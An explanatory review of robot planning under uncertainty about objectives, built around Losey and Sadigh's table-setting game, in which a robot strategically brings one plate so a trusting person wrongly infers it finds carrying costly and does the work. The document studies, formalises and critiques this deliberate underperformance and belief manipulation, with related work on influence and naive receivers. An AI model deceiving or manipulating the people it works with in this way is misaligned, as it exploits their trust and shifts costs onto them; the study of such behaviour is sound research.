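# Human models for robots under uncertainty about objectives: conservative, optimistic, rational and trusting assumptions

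## A robot with an objective and a person who has to infer it

In human–robot interaction, a person may share a task with a robot without knowing its objective, and has to infer it from what the robot does. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give the example of a person and a robot setting a table. The person asks the robot to bring two plates from the kitchen, and it returns with one. Assuming that the robot acts sensibly given its objective, the person concludes that carrying several plates is difficult for it, and carries the second plate themselves. The robot could have brought both, but it brought one so that the person would draw this conclusion and save it effort.

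A robot that plans in this way needs a human model, which is an assumption about what the person knows, how they learn and how they choose their actions. The robot might assume that the person already knows its objective, can be brought to believe anything, reasons fully about its motives, or takes its actions at face value. Each assumption leads to different behaviour, but all build on the same description of the interaction.

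### The interaction as a game

Losey and Sadigh model the interaction as a two-player game with a fixed number of time steps. The state, x, describes what matters about the world at a given moment, which in the table-setting example is the number of plates already laid. At each step, both players see the state and act at the same time. The robot takes an action u_r and the person takes an action u_h. These actions and the current state determine the next state. Each player has a reward function, which assigns a number to the state and the actions taken in it, and tries to maximize its own total reward over all the steps.

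Each reward function has an objective parameter that determines what the player values, θ_r for the robot and θ_h for the person. In the plate task, θ_r is a single number that weights the robot's carrying effort against the benefit of a full table. For an autonomous car, it would be a list of weights, one each for speed, distance from other cars, and so on.

The robot in this game knows both θ_r and θ_h, but the person knows only θ_h. The two objectives may differ, and even a small difference can cause trouble. At the table, for example, both players want the plates laid, but each would prefer that the other carry them.

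If the person did know θ_r, the players could settle what to do by a standard method of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other, so that neither player gains by changing course alone. Let R_r and R_h stand for the total rewards of robot and person, and let a star mark an equilibrium strategy. Then:

- u_r* is the robot strategy that maximises R_r(u_r, u_h*, θ_r)
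- u_h* is the person's strategy that maximises R_h(u_r*, u_h, θ_h)

Each player's strategy depends on both parameters, because each has to anticipate the other. When both players know both objectives, this pair of strategies is the complete-information equilibrium. A game may have more than one such equilibrium. If either player could reasonably do all the carrying when the other does none, "the robot carries" and "the person carries" are both equilibria, and players who settle on different ones will collide or leave the table bare. Losey and Sadigh assume that an equilibrium without random choices exists and that both players follow the same one, though they concede that real pairs often will not.

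The equilibrium remains useful when the person does not know θ_r, because it predicts what the robot would do for each possible value of θ_r. For example, the robot would bring two plates under one value and a single plate under another. The person can compare these predictions with what the robot does.

### How a belief changes

The comparison works on a belief, which is the person's probability distribution over θ_r or, in simpler models, their single best estimate of it. Bayes' rule gives the change in the distribution after an action:

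P(θ_r | action) ∝ P(action | θ_r) × P(θ_r)

The last term is the probability that the person gave to a value of θ_r before seeing the robot act. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that a robot with that value would have acted as this one did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two terms for each candidate value and then rescale the products so that they sum to one.

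Suppose the person considers only two kinds of robot, one whose objective puts a small penalty on carrying and one whose objective puts a large penalty on it. They give the first kind a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. They expect the first kind to come back with a single plate one time in five, and the second kind four times in five. The robot comes back with a single plate. Multiplying the probability of each kind by the probability that it returns with a single plate gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the small penalty and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the large one. The probability of a large penalty therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.63. A second trip with a single plate would raise it to 0.87.

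Two trips are therefore enough to reverse a fairly confident person's belief. Most of that change comes from the likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.8, which the person has to get from some theory of how robots choose what to do.

### Reading actions as means to a goal

A candidate for that theory comes from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers infer goals by inverting a mental model of planning. The model predicts the actions an agent would probably take, given its goal and surroundings, and these are mostly the efficient ones. Observers then use Bayes' rule to infer the probable goal from the actions they see. The model allows for some error by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the negative of the action's expected cost. The higher β is, the more often the agent takes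 the best action.

To test the idea, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Sixteen people rated how likely each goal was when the dot paused partway. A second group of sixteen saw more of the path, then judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. Predictions from the most successful version of the model, in which an agent occasionally changes its goal, correlated with the average ratings at 0.97 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second.

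These figures are very high, but a much cruder rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, came close with 0.96 and 0.91. The two accounts predict the same thing on most paths. In the first experiment they differ on a small set of trials in which the wall across the maze had a gap. In some of these, the dot went round the wall although the gap offered a shortcut to goal B. People then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest steps fitted both equally well. The cruder rule cannot produce that judgement because it uses only the dot's last movement, and the evidence against B is that the dot did not take the shortcut.

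The inference at the table has the same form. The plate the robot chose is informative because the robot left another behind. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar case, in which a robot takes two extra moves to go around a patch of mud and an observer may infer that mud is costly to it. Both inferences also require the premise that agents avoid cost as well as seek reward. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe this premise as a long-standing principle in accounts of intuitive psychology, and one that children apply by the age of five.

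Mazes reduce the agent to a point, but carrying plates involves arms, balance and effort. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extends inverse planning to agents with bodies. Its model gives an agent joints and hands, simulates gravity acting on nearby objects, and makes a plan exponentially less probable as the kinetic energy of its movements rises. In one experiment, 60 people inferred goals and actions from scenes of building with blocks. Across all the experiments, which also covered obstacle courses, the model matched human judgements more closely than simple geometric rules, a standard robotics planner without the physics, or OpenAI's GPT-5. This is good evidence that people take physical effort into account when they infer someone's goal.

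None of this evidence concerns robots. The bodies in the study by Shah and colleagues were human, and Baker and colleagues told their participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal. These instructions may have affected the answers. In the second experiment, participants were told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, and the model fitted their answers best with a lower β, as if they expected more erratic agents and read less into each step. The second task was also harder, which could also explain the lower β. A person who doubts that a robot has any aim should learn little from the plate it leaves behind.

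People extend the habit to robots, though less uniformly. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of studies with infants and toddlers, reports that infants can identify the goal of a humanoid robot's action from about six and a half months. At twelve months, they follow a robot's gaze but do not expect to find an object where it looks, as they do with a human. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that adults interpret a robot's behaviour much as they would a person's when its social cues are clear, but less well when the cues differ from what they expect. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected 816 responses from people who had watched robots learning a task. Many attributed goals to the robot, such as efficiency, but one observer was "not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind".

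Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested the inverse-planning account with 432 people recruited online. A simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects that stood close together, either directly or along a path that bent away from the other object. If observers infer goals by Bayes' rule and assume efficient motion, they should identify the target sooner from the bent path, and the direct path should be closer to what they expect. The first prediction held, with a small effect, but the second failed for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

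So people may assume that a robot acts efficiently and still disagree about what is efficient for it. At the table, someone who thinks the robot's gripper is clumsy will infer less from seeing it carry a single plate than someone who has watched it carry a stack. To predict what a person will conclude, the robot has to know what that person believes it can do.

In the experiment closest to the plate case, people had to learn the objective parameter itself. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, showed participants examples of a simulated car's driving, then asked them to pick out its trajectory in new traffic situations. The car's θ_r was a set of weights on features such as closeness to another car, acceleration and turning. A perfect reasoner would discard every θ_r for which the observed trajectory was not optimal, and could identify the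 weights from a single well-chosen example. One example was not enough for the 161 participants who passed an attention check, spread over six conditions. People did better with examples chosen for an approximate learner, who keeps any θ_r whose best trajectory is close to the observed one (p = 0.025). The comparison somewhat favors the approximate model, because Huang and colleagues had first selected it as the best of five.

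Their other finding is harder to reconcile with inverse planning. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think that it would always merge in front. On the cases they had not seen, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. If they had been inferring the car's objective, a true example of its driving should not have made their predictions worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly expect the robot to repeat what they saw, without inferring its objective, or may first guess which manoeuvre it will choose and only then fill in the details. Inverse planning is a reasonable first approximation to how people interpret a robot's behaviour, but it is weakest at predicting what a particular person will conclude from one or two actions, which is where it would be most useful to a robot.

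### Who is uncertain about whom

Much of robotics studies the opposite problem, in which the person has an objective and the robot must infer it. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024), a person organising a bedroom asks a robot to hand over a book. The robot does not know the person's reward function, so it assumes that their actions so far have served some overall plan and uses them to work out which book they mean. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* describes a robot that recognises a person's plan by inverse planning and then carries out the next step for them. The reasoning is the same as at the table, with the roles exchanged. When the person's objective is also the robot's own, the result is an assistance game. Sometimes neither side knows the other's objective, as in the general setting of *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence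 Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025).

In the main case, the robot has a large advantage over the person because it already knows what the person wants and can devote all its planning to what the person will think. This is a strong assumption, since a real robot would have to learn θ_h and could get it wrong. But the assumption isolates the question of what a robot will do with a person's uncertainty when the robot has none of its own.

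### Two senses of trust

In most research on robots, trust is a person's confidence that the robot can do its job. A person who trusts the robot in this sense sends it to the kitchen without checking on it. Losey and Sadigh mention earlier systems that estimate a person's trust from past interactions, or try to raise it by explaining the robot's decisions. In that work, the robot and the person share an objective, and the robot should maximize that trust.

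A trusting person, in Losey and Sadigh's sense, assumes that the robot's actions are not meant to influence them. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in the person's behaviour that the robot causes and that improves the robot's own performance. The trusting person interprets the single plate as the choice of a robot that is simply pursuing its objective, as if everyone already knew it.

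The two senses of trust can conflict. Because the person at the table trusts the robot's motives, they end up with a low opinion of its ability to carry plates. Someone with more confidence in its ability would have found the single plate suspicious.

People can be suspicious in this way. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, so that an observer infers whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. They note that even young infants make such judgements. Suspicion would change one number in the earlier calculation. A person who thinks that a robot with a small penalty for carrying might also hold back, to get them to do the work, could put the chance of a single plate from such a robot at 0.7 instead of 0.2. The products are then 0.49 and 0.24, and the probability that the penalty is large rises only from 0.30 to 0.33, compared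 with 0.63 for a trusting person who sees the same plate.

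## Four assumptions about the person and the behaviour each produces

How much a single plate persuades depends on who sees it, so the robot has to plan with some model of the person. Losey and Sadigh compare four such models. In all of them, the robot chooses its strategy by the same rule:

- u_r maximises R_r(u_r, u_h, θ_r)

Let u_h be the strategy the robot expects from the person, which is the only thing that changes between models. The person always maximises their own reward, R_h, but the models differ in what the person thinks the robot is doing. Let u_r*(θ) be the strategy of a robot with objective θ in the complete-information equilibrium, and let v_r(θ) be its strategy when it also takes the person's belief, b, into account. E_b is the average over that belief, with each value of θ weighted by its probability.

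| Human model | What the person maximises | What they take the robot to be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | R_h(u_r*(θ_r), u_h, θ_h) | Pursuing θ_r, which they know |
| Optimistic | R_h(u_r*(θ̃), u_h, θ_h) | Pursuing θ̃, a value that the robot has picked for them to believe |
| Rational | E_b[R_h(v_r(θ), u_h, θ_h)] | Pursuing an unknown θ, with an eye to what they believe |
| Trusting | E_b[R_h(u_r*(θ), u_h, θ_h)] | Pursuing an unknown θ, as if they already knew it |

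A conservative robot assumes that the person already knows its true objective, θ_r. Under this assumption, the person has nothing to learn from the robot's actions, so the robot gains nothing by misleading them about its objective. Losey and Sadigh call this robot conservative because it never tries to exploit the person's uncertainty. But the person is still uncertain about θ_r, so they may not respond as the robot expects.

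An optimistic robot replaces θ_r with whichever value θ̃ brings the most useful reply. The formula leaves out how the person comes to believe that θ̃ is the robot's objective. The person believes this from the first step, and the robot does not have to act as if it were true.

A rational person has only a belief about θ_r, but knows that the robot is aware of this belief and plans around it. This makes the problem circular, because the robot's strategy is a best reply to the person's, and the person's is a best reply to the strategies of all the robots they might be facing. A solution is a set of strategies that meets both conditions at once. Game theorists call it a Bayesian equilibrium, and they call each possible value of θ_r a type.

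The trusting person's formula is the same except that u_r*(θ) replaces v_r(θ). Since u_r*(θ) does not depend on anyone's belief, the robot can compute it in advance for every θ, which removes the circularity and makes planning much easier.

The person uses that term, the strategy they imagine the robot follows, both to predict what the robot will do next and to interpret what it has just done. In the second use, the imagined strategy supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A trusting person can apply the rule correctly and still reach a false conclusion, because they have the wrong idea of how robots choose.

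### The plate task

Losey and Sadigh turn the table-setting example into a two-round game small enough to solve by hand. In each round, the robot and the person can each bring zero, one or two plates, but a prohibitive penalty keeps them from carrying at the same time. At the end, each receives one point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Each also loses points for their own effort, calculated each round as θ times the square of the number of plates they carried. The robot's θ_r is 0.2 and the person's θ_h is 0.25.

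The first case is a robot that ignores its influence on the person. One plate earns it one point and carries a penalty of θ_r. A second plate earns another point and raises the penalty by 3θ_r, to 4θ_r. The robot therefore brings two plates if θ_r is below 1/3, one if it is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is above 1.

A robot that expects the person to take over predicts that if it brings two plates in the first round, the person will see that it carries easily and leave the second round to it as well. Four plates then reach the table, and the robot's reward is 4 − 8θ_r. If it brings one plate and the person then brings two, its reward is 3 − θ_r. Bringing one is better when θ_r is above 1/7, or about 0.14, so the cut-off is lower than the previous 1/3.

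At 0.2, which is between the two cut-offs, the robot brings two plates if it ignores its influence on the person and one if it expects the person to respond.

The person's estimate of θ_r after seeing one plate depends on the cut-off they assume. Suppose that before the first round they have a uniform prior over θ_r between 0 and 1.5. A trusting person thinks that only robots with θ_r between 1/3 and 1 bring one plate. All values in that range remain equally likely, so their average estimate is the midpoint, 2/3. A rational person knows that the range is 1/7 to 1, so their average estimate is 4/7.

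Losey and Sadigh also solve the game under a second prior, which they call a Boltzmann distribution. It makes the person confident from the start that θ_r is small. Their results for both priors are:

| Human model | Prior | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Person's estimate of θ_r | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | none | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4 |
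| Optimistic | none | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | above 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 4/7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | Boltzmann | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | Boltzmann | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |

The conservative robot carries all four plates, which takes 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 off its reward and leaves it with 2.4, while the person carries none and receives 4. The optimistic robot leaves all the carrying to the person, whose reward drops by 0.25 × 8 = 2. With a trusting person, the robot brings one plate and loses 0.2, the person brings two and loses 1, and only three of the four plates reach the table.

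The robot would prefer the optimistic outcome, but it cannot reach it by influencing a trusting person's belief. In the first round the person has not yet seen the robot act and carries no plates, presumably because they cannot rule out a collision. If the robot also brings none, the person may well conclude that its θ_r is above 1 and bring two plates in the second round. The robot's reward is then only 2, because no plates were brought in the first round. Bringing one plate is a compromise that still persuades the person and adds a plate in the first round.

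The table also shows that reasoning about the robot's motives does not always protect the person. Under the uniform prior, the rational person carries two plates, as the trusting person does, although Losey and Sadigh write that a rational person is always reluctant to carry a plate because the robot may be misleading them. The rational person knows that some of the robots that bring one plate could easily have brought two, but these robots, with θ_r between 1/7 and 1/3, make up only two ninths of the range from 1/7 to 1. Carrying two plates is therefore a reasonable bet, but the person loses it with this robot.

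Economists call this pooling. Robots of many types bring the same single plate, so a person who sees it cannot tell the robots apart, however well the person reasons. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) calls a robot opaque if its actions do not reveal its type, and studies the case where robot and person share an objective. In the table example their objectives differ, and pooling benefits the robots that could have carried more.

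Trust changes the person's reward only under the Boltzmann prior, where the trusting person gets 2 and the rational person gets 4. Under the uniform prior, the trusting person's estimate is too high, at 2/3 instead of 4/7, but both estimates are above 1/3 and lead to the same decision. Under the Boltzmann prior, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1/3. Both people start with good reason to think that θ_r is small. The rational person still thinks so after the robot brings one plate, but the trusting person does not, because they assume that no robot with a small θ_r would bring just one.

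### Does the rational solution hold together?

The rational model protects the person only in the Boltzmann case. Losey and Sadigh give the prior a parameter, a = 0.1, but do not define it or show their calculation. The calculation below is a reconstruction from their rules, not a result they reported.

The natural reading is a prior with density proportional to exp(−θ/0.1), which puts θ_r below 1/3 with a probability of about 96 per cent. Under this prior, the average over the range from 1/3 to 1 is 0.43, which matches the published estimate for the trusting person. For the rational person, the average over the range from 1/7 to 1 is about 0.24, while the paper has 0.22. The difference may come from rounding θ to a grid of values, and it doesn't affect what follows because both numbers are well below 1/3. About 85 per cent of the robots that would bring one plate to a trusting person could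 have brought two under this prior.

The paper next claims that one plate does not convince a rational person that θ_r is above 1/3, so the person leaves the second round to the robot. But then a robot with θ_r below 1/3 that brings one plate and has to bring two in the second round gets 3 − 5θ_r, which is less than the 4 − 8θ_r it gets by bringing two from the start. Such robots will therefore bring two plates from the start, and only robots above 1/3 will bring one. A rational person who understands this should be convinced by a single plate after all. If they are, robots from 1/7 upwards will start to imitate, the estimate will drop to 0.24, and the plate will stop being convincing.

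This argument keeps returning to its starting point because of an implicit rule about who carries in the last round, when someone has to. The paper states the rule only for the case in which θ_r and θ_h are both below 1/3, when the robot carries. Its other results imply that the person takes over once their estimate of θ_r is above 1/3. The rewards do not require this. If the person goes, they bring two plates at a cost of 1 and gain 1 overall. If they stay and the robot goes, they gain 1 or 2, depending on how many plates it brings, at no cost to themselves, so they have no reason to go unless they expect the robot to stay behind.

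Other rules give stable answers:

- **The robot always carries last.** No robot below 1/3 holds back, and the robot at 0.2 carries all four plates.
- **The person always carries last after seeing one plate.** Every robot between 1/7 and 1 brings one, including the robot at 0.2, even though the person knows that most of them could do more.
- **A shared lottery decides after one plate.** Both players see the result, so they never collide.

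If the lottery makes the person carry with probability p, bringing one plate is worth 3 − θ_r(5 − 4p) to a robot with θ_r below 1/3, and the robot's cut-off is 1/(3 + 4p). Under the paper's threshold, the lottery applies when the person's estimate is exactly 1/3. The estimate is 1/3 when the cut-off is about 0.23, which makes p about 0.32. The robot with θ_r = 0.2 is below the cut-off, so it carries everything.

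So the published actions and rewards hold under two of these three rules. The paper's explanation, that the prior is too strong for one plate to overturn, is incomplete because a strong prior protects a rational person only if the rule does not give them the last round whenever the robot holds back.

### Choosing among equilibria

The last round has more than one equilibrium because either player could do the carrying, and the rewards don't determine which one the players reach. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025) calls this the equilibrium selection problem and illustrates it with a two-agent game that has two mirror-image equilibria, one with both choices at about 0.71 and the other with both at about −0.71. The agents may be unable to tell each other which equilibrium they prefer.

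*When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) notes that interactions among several robots frequently have more than one equilibrium. Most work on equilibrium selection tries to make a robot cope with partners who may be following any of them. The paper instead examines when a team should communicate to rule out the poor ones. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) proposes a way for two vehicles to agree on one equilibrium when they must pass each other in a tight space.

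The robot can try to work out which equilibrium a human partner has in mind. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) suppose that people choose an equilibrium according to social norms and their own personality. Their robot picks up and places objects close to a simulated person who is defensive, selfish or norm-following, and infers the person's equilibrium as they work. The robot had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner. In a study with human participants, it performed about as well as pairs of people. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) also uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's equilibrium. Listing every equilibrium is usually impossible, so the method works from a sample and cannot identify any equilibrium outside it.

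In these studies the robot knows what everyone wants but is unsure about the convention. A person at the table could be unsure of both. If the robot comes back with one plate, the person cannot tell from that alone whether it finds carrying hard or thinks the rest is the person's job. Losey and Sadigh exclude this ambiguity by assuming a shared equilibrium, so the estimates of 2/3 and 4/7 apply only to a person who already knows the robot's conventions.

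### Naive receivers

Economists studied trusting people before roboticists did, in models of advice. In the standard model, a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on what the sender says. The sender wants a higher action than the one that is best for the receiver. If the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver knows about this bias, some information is lost, but the receiver is not misled on average.

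Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add receivers who believe the literal message. Their main example is a financial analyst whose forecasts reach a whole market. The true state is x, which would also be the best action for an investor, while the analyst wants the average investor to choose x + b. A fraction α of investors is naive. In the solution that Kartik and colleagues derive, the analyst always reports

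m = x + b/α

The sophisticated investors subtract b/α and choose x, while the naive ones choose x + b/α. The average choice is x + b, which is what the analyst wanted. If b is 1, the analyst exaggerates by 4 when a quarter of investors are naive and by 10 when a tenth are. As naive investors become rarer, each of them loses more, because the analyst has to exaggerate more to move the average by the same amount.

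A trusting person is a naive receiver of actions. They interpret one plate as if it came from a conservative robot, so in place of a literal meaning, it means that θ_r is between 1/3 and 1. The rational person corresponds to the sophisticated investor, who knows that the language has been inflated.

The rational person does worse at the table than the sophisticated investor does in the market because the robot has far fewer messages available than the analyst. The analyst has an unlimited supply of higher numbers and uses a different one for each state, so the investor can recover x exactly. Kartik and colleagues stress that their result depends on this unlimited supply. If the state has an upper limit, the messages are fully revealing only up to some threshold. The robot can send only three messages (zero, one or two plates), so many types must share each one.

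Kartik and colleagues also distinguish false beliefs from imprecise ones, and reserve "deception" for creating and exploiting false beliefs. The rational person's estimate of 4/7 is imprecise because it is wrong about this robot but right on average about robots that bring one plate. The trusting person's estimate of 2/3 is false because it is too high even on average.

Unlike the analyst, the robot gives up some value to send its message. In the first round, two plates would be worth 1.2 to the robot at 0.2 and one plate is worth 0.8, so it loses 0.4 by holding back. It recovers this loss because the person then does the carrying in the second round, saving it 0.8 in effort. Kartik and colleagues show that exaggeration can survive such losses. In a version of their model where every receiver is sophisticated but lying reduces the sender's payoff, the sender still inflates the message until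 the loss from lying further cancels the gain.

Their results for a single receiver are closer still to the robot's situation, since the robot faces one person and not a market. Here too, the sender inflates the message if the receiver may be naive. Kartik and colleagues point out that the sender only has to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the receiver could be naive. In the same way, a robot will hold back plates from someone who is not trusting at all if it models them as trusting.

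In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) find that when a receiver may be naive, senders inflate their language and the resulting action is biased, but the messages carry more precise information than they would if everyone were fully strategic. In *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, Chen (2011) also allows for honest senders and finds that a strategic receiver may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. Similarly, a sceptical person at the table may be no more impressed by a more dramatic display of reluctance.

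### How many steps ahead people think

Level-k models describe people who are more suspicious than the trusting person but less so than the rational one. The models start from a simple rule called level 0. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) used such players to explain how the Allies could mislead the Germans about where they would land on D-Day. In a standard equilibrium, an army should ignore any message its enemy can send without giving anything up. In a later lecture, *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) explains that when many players think only a few steps ahead, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of receiver, but messages again have no effect if nearly everyone is sophisticated.

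Where one side sends messages, Crawford takes level 0 to be a truthful sender and a credulous receiver. Hearing a message, people first try to understand what it literally means, and think about the sender's motives afterwards. Applied to the plate task, this gives the following sequence:

1. The level-0 robot is conservative, and the level-0 person takes its actions at face value. This is the trusting person.
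2. The level-1 robot exploits that trust, and brings one plate if its θ_r is between 1/7 and 1.
3. The level-1 person allows for this, and arrives at an estimate of 4/7 under the uniform prior or about 0.24 under the Boltzmann prior.
4. The level-2 robot replies to the level-1 person.

Under the uniform prior, the sequence stops changing almost at once, because the level-1 person still carries two plates and so the level-2 robot behaves like the level-1 robot. Under the Boltzmann prior, the sequence never settles. The level-1 person refuses to take over, so a level-2 robot below 1/3 carries everything. The level-2 person then realises that only robots above 1/3 bring one plate, and takes over when the robot brings one. The level-3 robot then holds plates back again.

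This is the circle from the reconstruction above, and it suggests a different reading of the paper's last row. A level-1 person and a level-2 robot would produce both the estimate calculated from the 1/7 cut-off and the robot's choice to carry all four plates. Losey and Sadigh present this result as full rationality, but it requires only one more step of suspicion than trust does.

People in laboratory experiments seem to reason only a few steps about what others will do. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver did best by matching the true number, and the sender did best if the receiver went above it by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the treatment. When the gap was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When it was 2, receivers in every equilibrium ignored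 the message and always chose 3. The actual senders exaggerated, but they were more truthful, and the receivers more credulous, than any equilibrium predicts. Much of the behaviour matched levels 1 to 3 of reasoning. A level-1 sender adds the gap to the true number, a level-1 receiver subtracts the gap from the message, a level-2 sender adds it twice, and so on.

These receivers knew exactly what the sender stood to gain, and still believed too much of what they were told. This favours a model closer to trust than to full rationality, though not the fully trusting model, because a level-1 receiver does discount what they hear. The receivers were reading numbers sent by other people. Someone watching a robot carry plates may not think of the plates as a message, and so might be more trusting than these receivers were.

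Level-k models also depend heavily on their starting assumption about the person. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) uses a level-k model for tasks in which a person and a robot steer the same system towards a shared goal. Its level-0 person plans as though the robot were not there. At the table, that person would carry two plates in both rounds, and the robot's best reply would be to carry none. The optimistic robot plans for the same outcome, but the level-0 person has no belief about θ_r for a robot to change.

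Ascencio Trejo and colleagues have the robot estimate the person's level of reasoning during the task. Beforehand, they compute a set of strategies by alternating best replies between person and robot, with the Nash equilibrium as the limit of unlimited reasoning. During the task, the robot compares how the system moves with what each of the person's strategies predicts, and shifts probability towards those that fit, giving less weight to older observations. It then chooses its next action using the whole distribution. In simulations, the robot met its objective better this way than by replying only to the most probable level or averaging its stored strategies. The study had no human participants, and the method can describe a person only in terms of the strategies computed beforehand.

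*Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) reports that an agent that always reasons at one fixed level may do badly against a partner who is not exactly one level below it. In the plate task under the Boltzmann prior, suppose that the robot at 0.2 brings one plate to a sceptical person, who leaves the second round to the robot. The robot then has to bring two plates and ends with a reward of 2. Carrying normally would have given it 2.4, and holding back with a trusting person would have given it 2.8. Holding back therefore gains or loses 0.4 compared with carrying normally, so it raises the expected reward only if the person is more likely to be trusting than not.

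## Planning against a trusting person

Since a trusting person does not consider that the robot may be trying to influence them, the robot can treat them as part of its surroundings. Losey and Sadigh show that the interaction then becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent making a series of choices. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward.

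### From two players to one

In most robot planning, the state describes only the task. Here it has three parts:

s = (x, θ_h, b)

Besides the task state, x, it includes the person's objective, θ_h, and their belief, b. Together, the three determine what a trusting person will do next. The robot then plans in four steps:

1. It solves the complete-information game for every possible value of θ and stores the strategy u_r*(θ) that a conservative robot with that value would follow.
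2. It predicts the person's action in each state. The person weights the stored strategies by their belief and makes the plan with the highest expected reward against them. The robot uses only the next action in this plan, because the person's belief may change after every step and they will then plan again.
3. It works out which state each of its own actions would lead to. Both players' actions change x, the robot's action changes b through the person's learning rule, and θ_h stays the same.
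4. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the best action in each state.

The fourth step is ordinary dynamic programming. If V_t(s) is the most reward the robot can still collect from state s at time t, then

V_t(s) = max over u_r of [ r_r(x, u_r, u_h(s), θ_r) + V_{t+1}(s′) ]

where r_r is the robot's reward for a single step, u_h(s) is the action it predicts for the person, and s′ is the next state.

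In the plate task, the robot uses these steps to compare the beliefs that would follow from bringing zero, one or two plates, and as a result it brings one.

The robot's reward doesn't include the person's belief, which matters only because it changes what the person does later. The plan therefore includes communicative actions whenever the later gain is larger than the immediate loss. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect with a more general version of this state, in which the person may be learning about the robot's physical properties or changing their own goal. In one simulation, a person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays and does not notice that only one of them has room. The robot is rewarded for doing the task and for overriding the person as little as possible, but not for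 changing their mind. It still intervened strongly at first, which changed the person's goal to the right tray, and it needed to intervene less afterwards. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed never intervened strongly enough to change it, and eventually gave up and carried out the person's commands.

It follows from the equation that changing the person's belief helps only through their later actions, so a communicative action in the last round only reduces reward. The earlier the robot changes the belief, the more of the task remains to benefit from the change.

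### Control through what the person infers

Losey and Sadigh describe the interaction with a trusting person as underactuated, a term engineers use for machines with fewer motors than ways of moving. The usual example is a pole hinged to a cart. The motor drives only the cart, so the controller has to move the pole indirectly, through the cart's motion. Similarly, a robot setting the table cannot directly make the person carry plates. It can only bring more or fewer plates itself and let the person draw a conclusion.

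Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, derive the same structure for a robot car that repeatedly merges in front of a human driver. Their equations for the interaction start with two inputs, the robot's action and the driver's. They then replace the driver's action with a model of how the driver chooses it, which leaves only the robot's action as an input. The driver's belief about how defensive the robot car is is represented by a number between 0 and 1. It affects their driving only by changing how much weight they currently give to making progress and to avoiding a collision. If the robot car merges assertively, the driver comes to think of it as less defensive, gives more weight to safety, and is more likely to yield next time.

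The robot therefore depends on two predictions: that its action will change the person's belief in the expected direction, and that the new belief will change what the person does. At the table, the second prediction can be wrong even if the first is right, because the person changes what they carry only if their estimate crosses 1/3.

### What the planning costs

The game can still be hard to solve after it is turned into a single-agent problem, because the robot needs a complete-information equilibrium for every θ. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that computing these equilibria quickly becomes infeasible when states and actions have many dimensions. In the plate task, which has three actions and two rounds, computing them takes a few lines of algebra.

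The belief also adds computation because the robot has to plan for every belief the person might come to hold. If the robot considers five candidate values of θ_r and rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 1,001 possible beliefs. With eleven candidate values there are 184,756, and the robot has to combine each belief with every state of the task.

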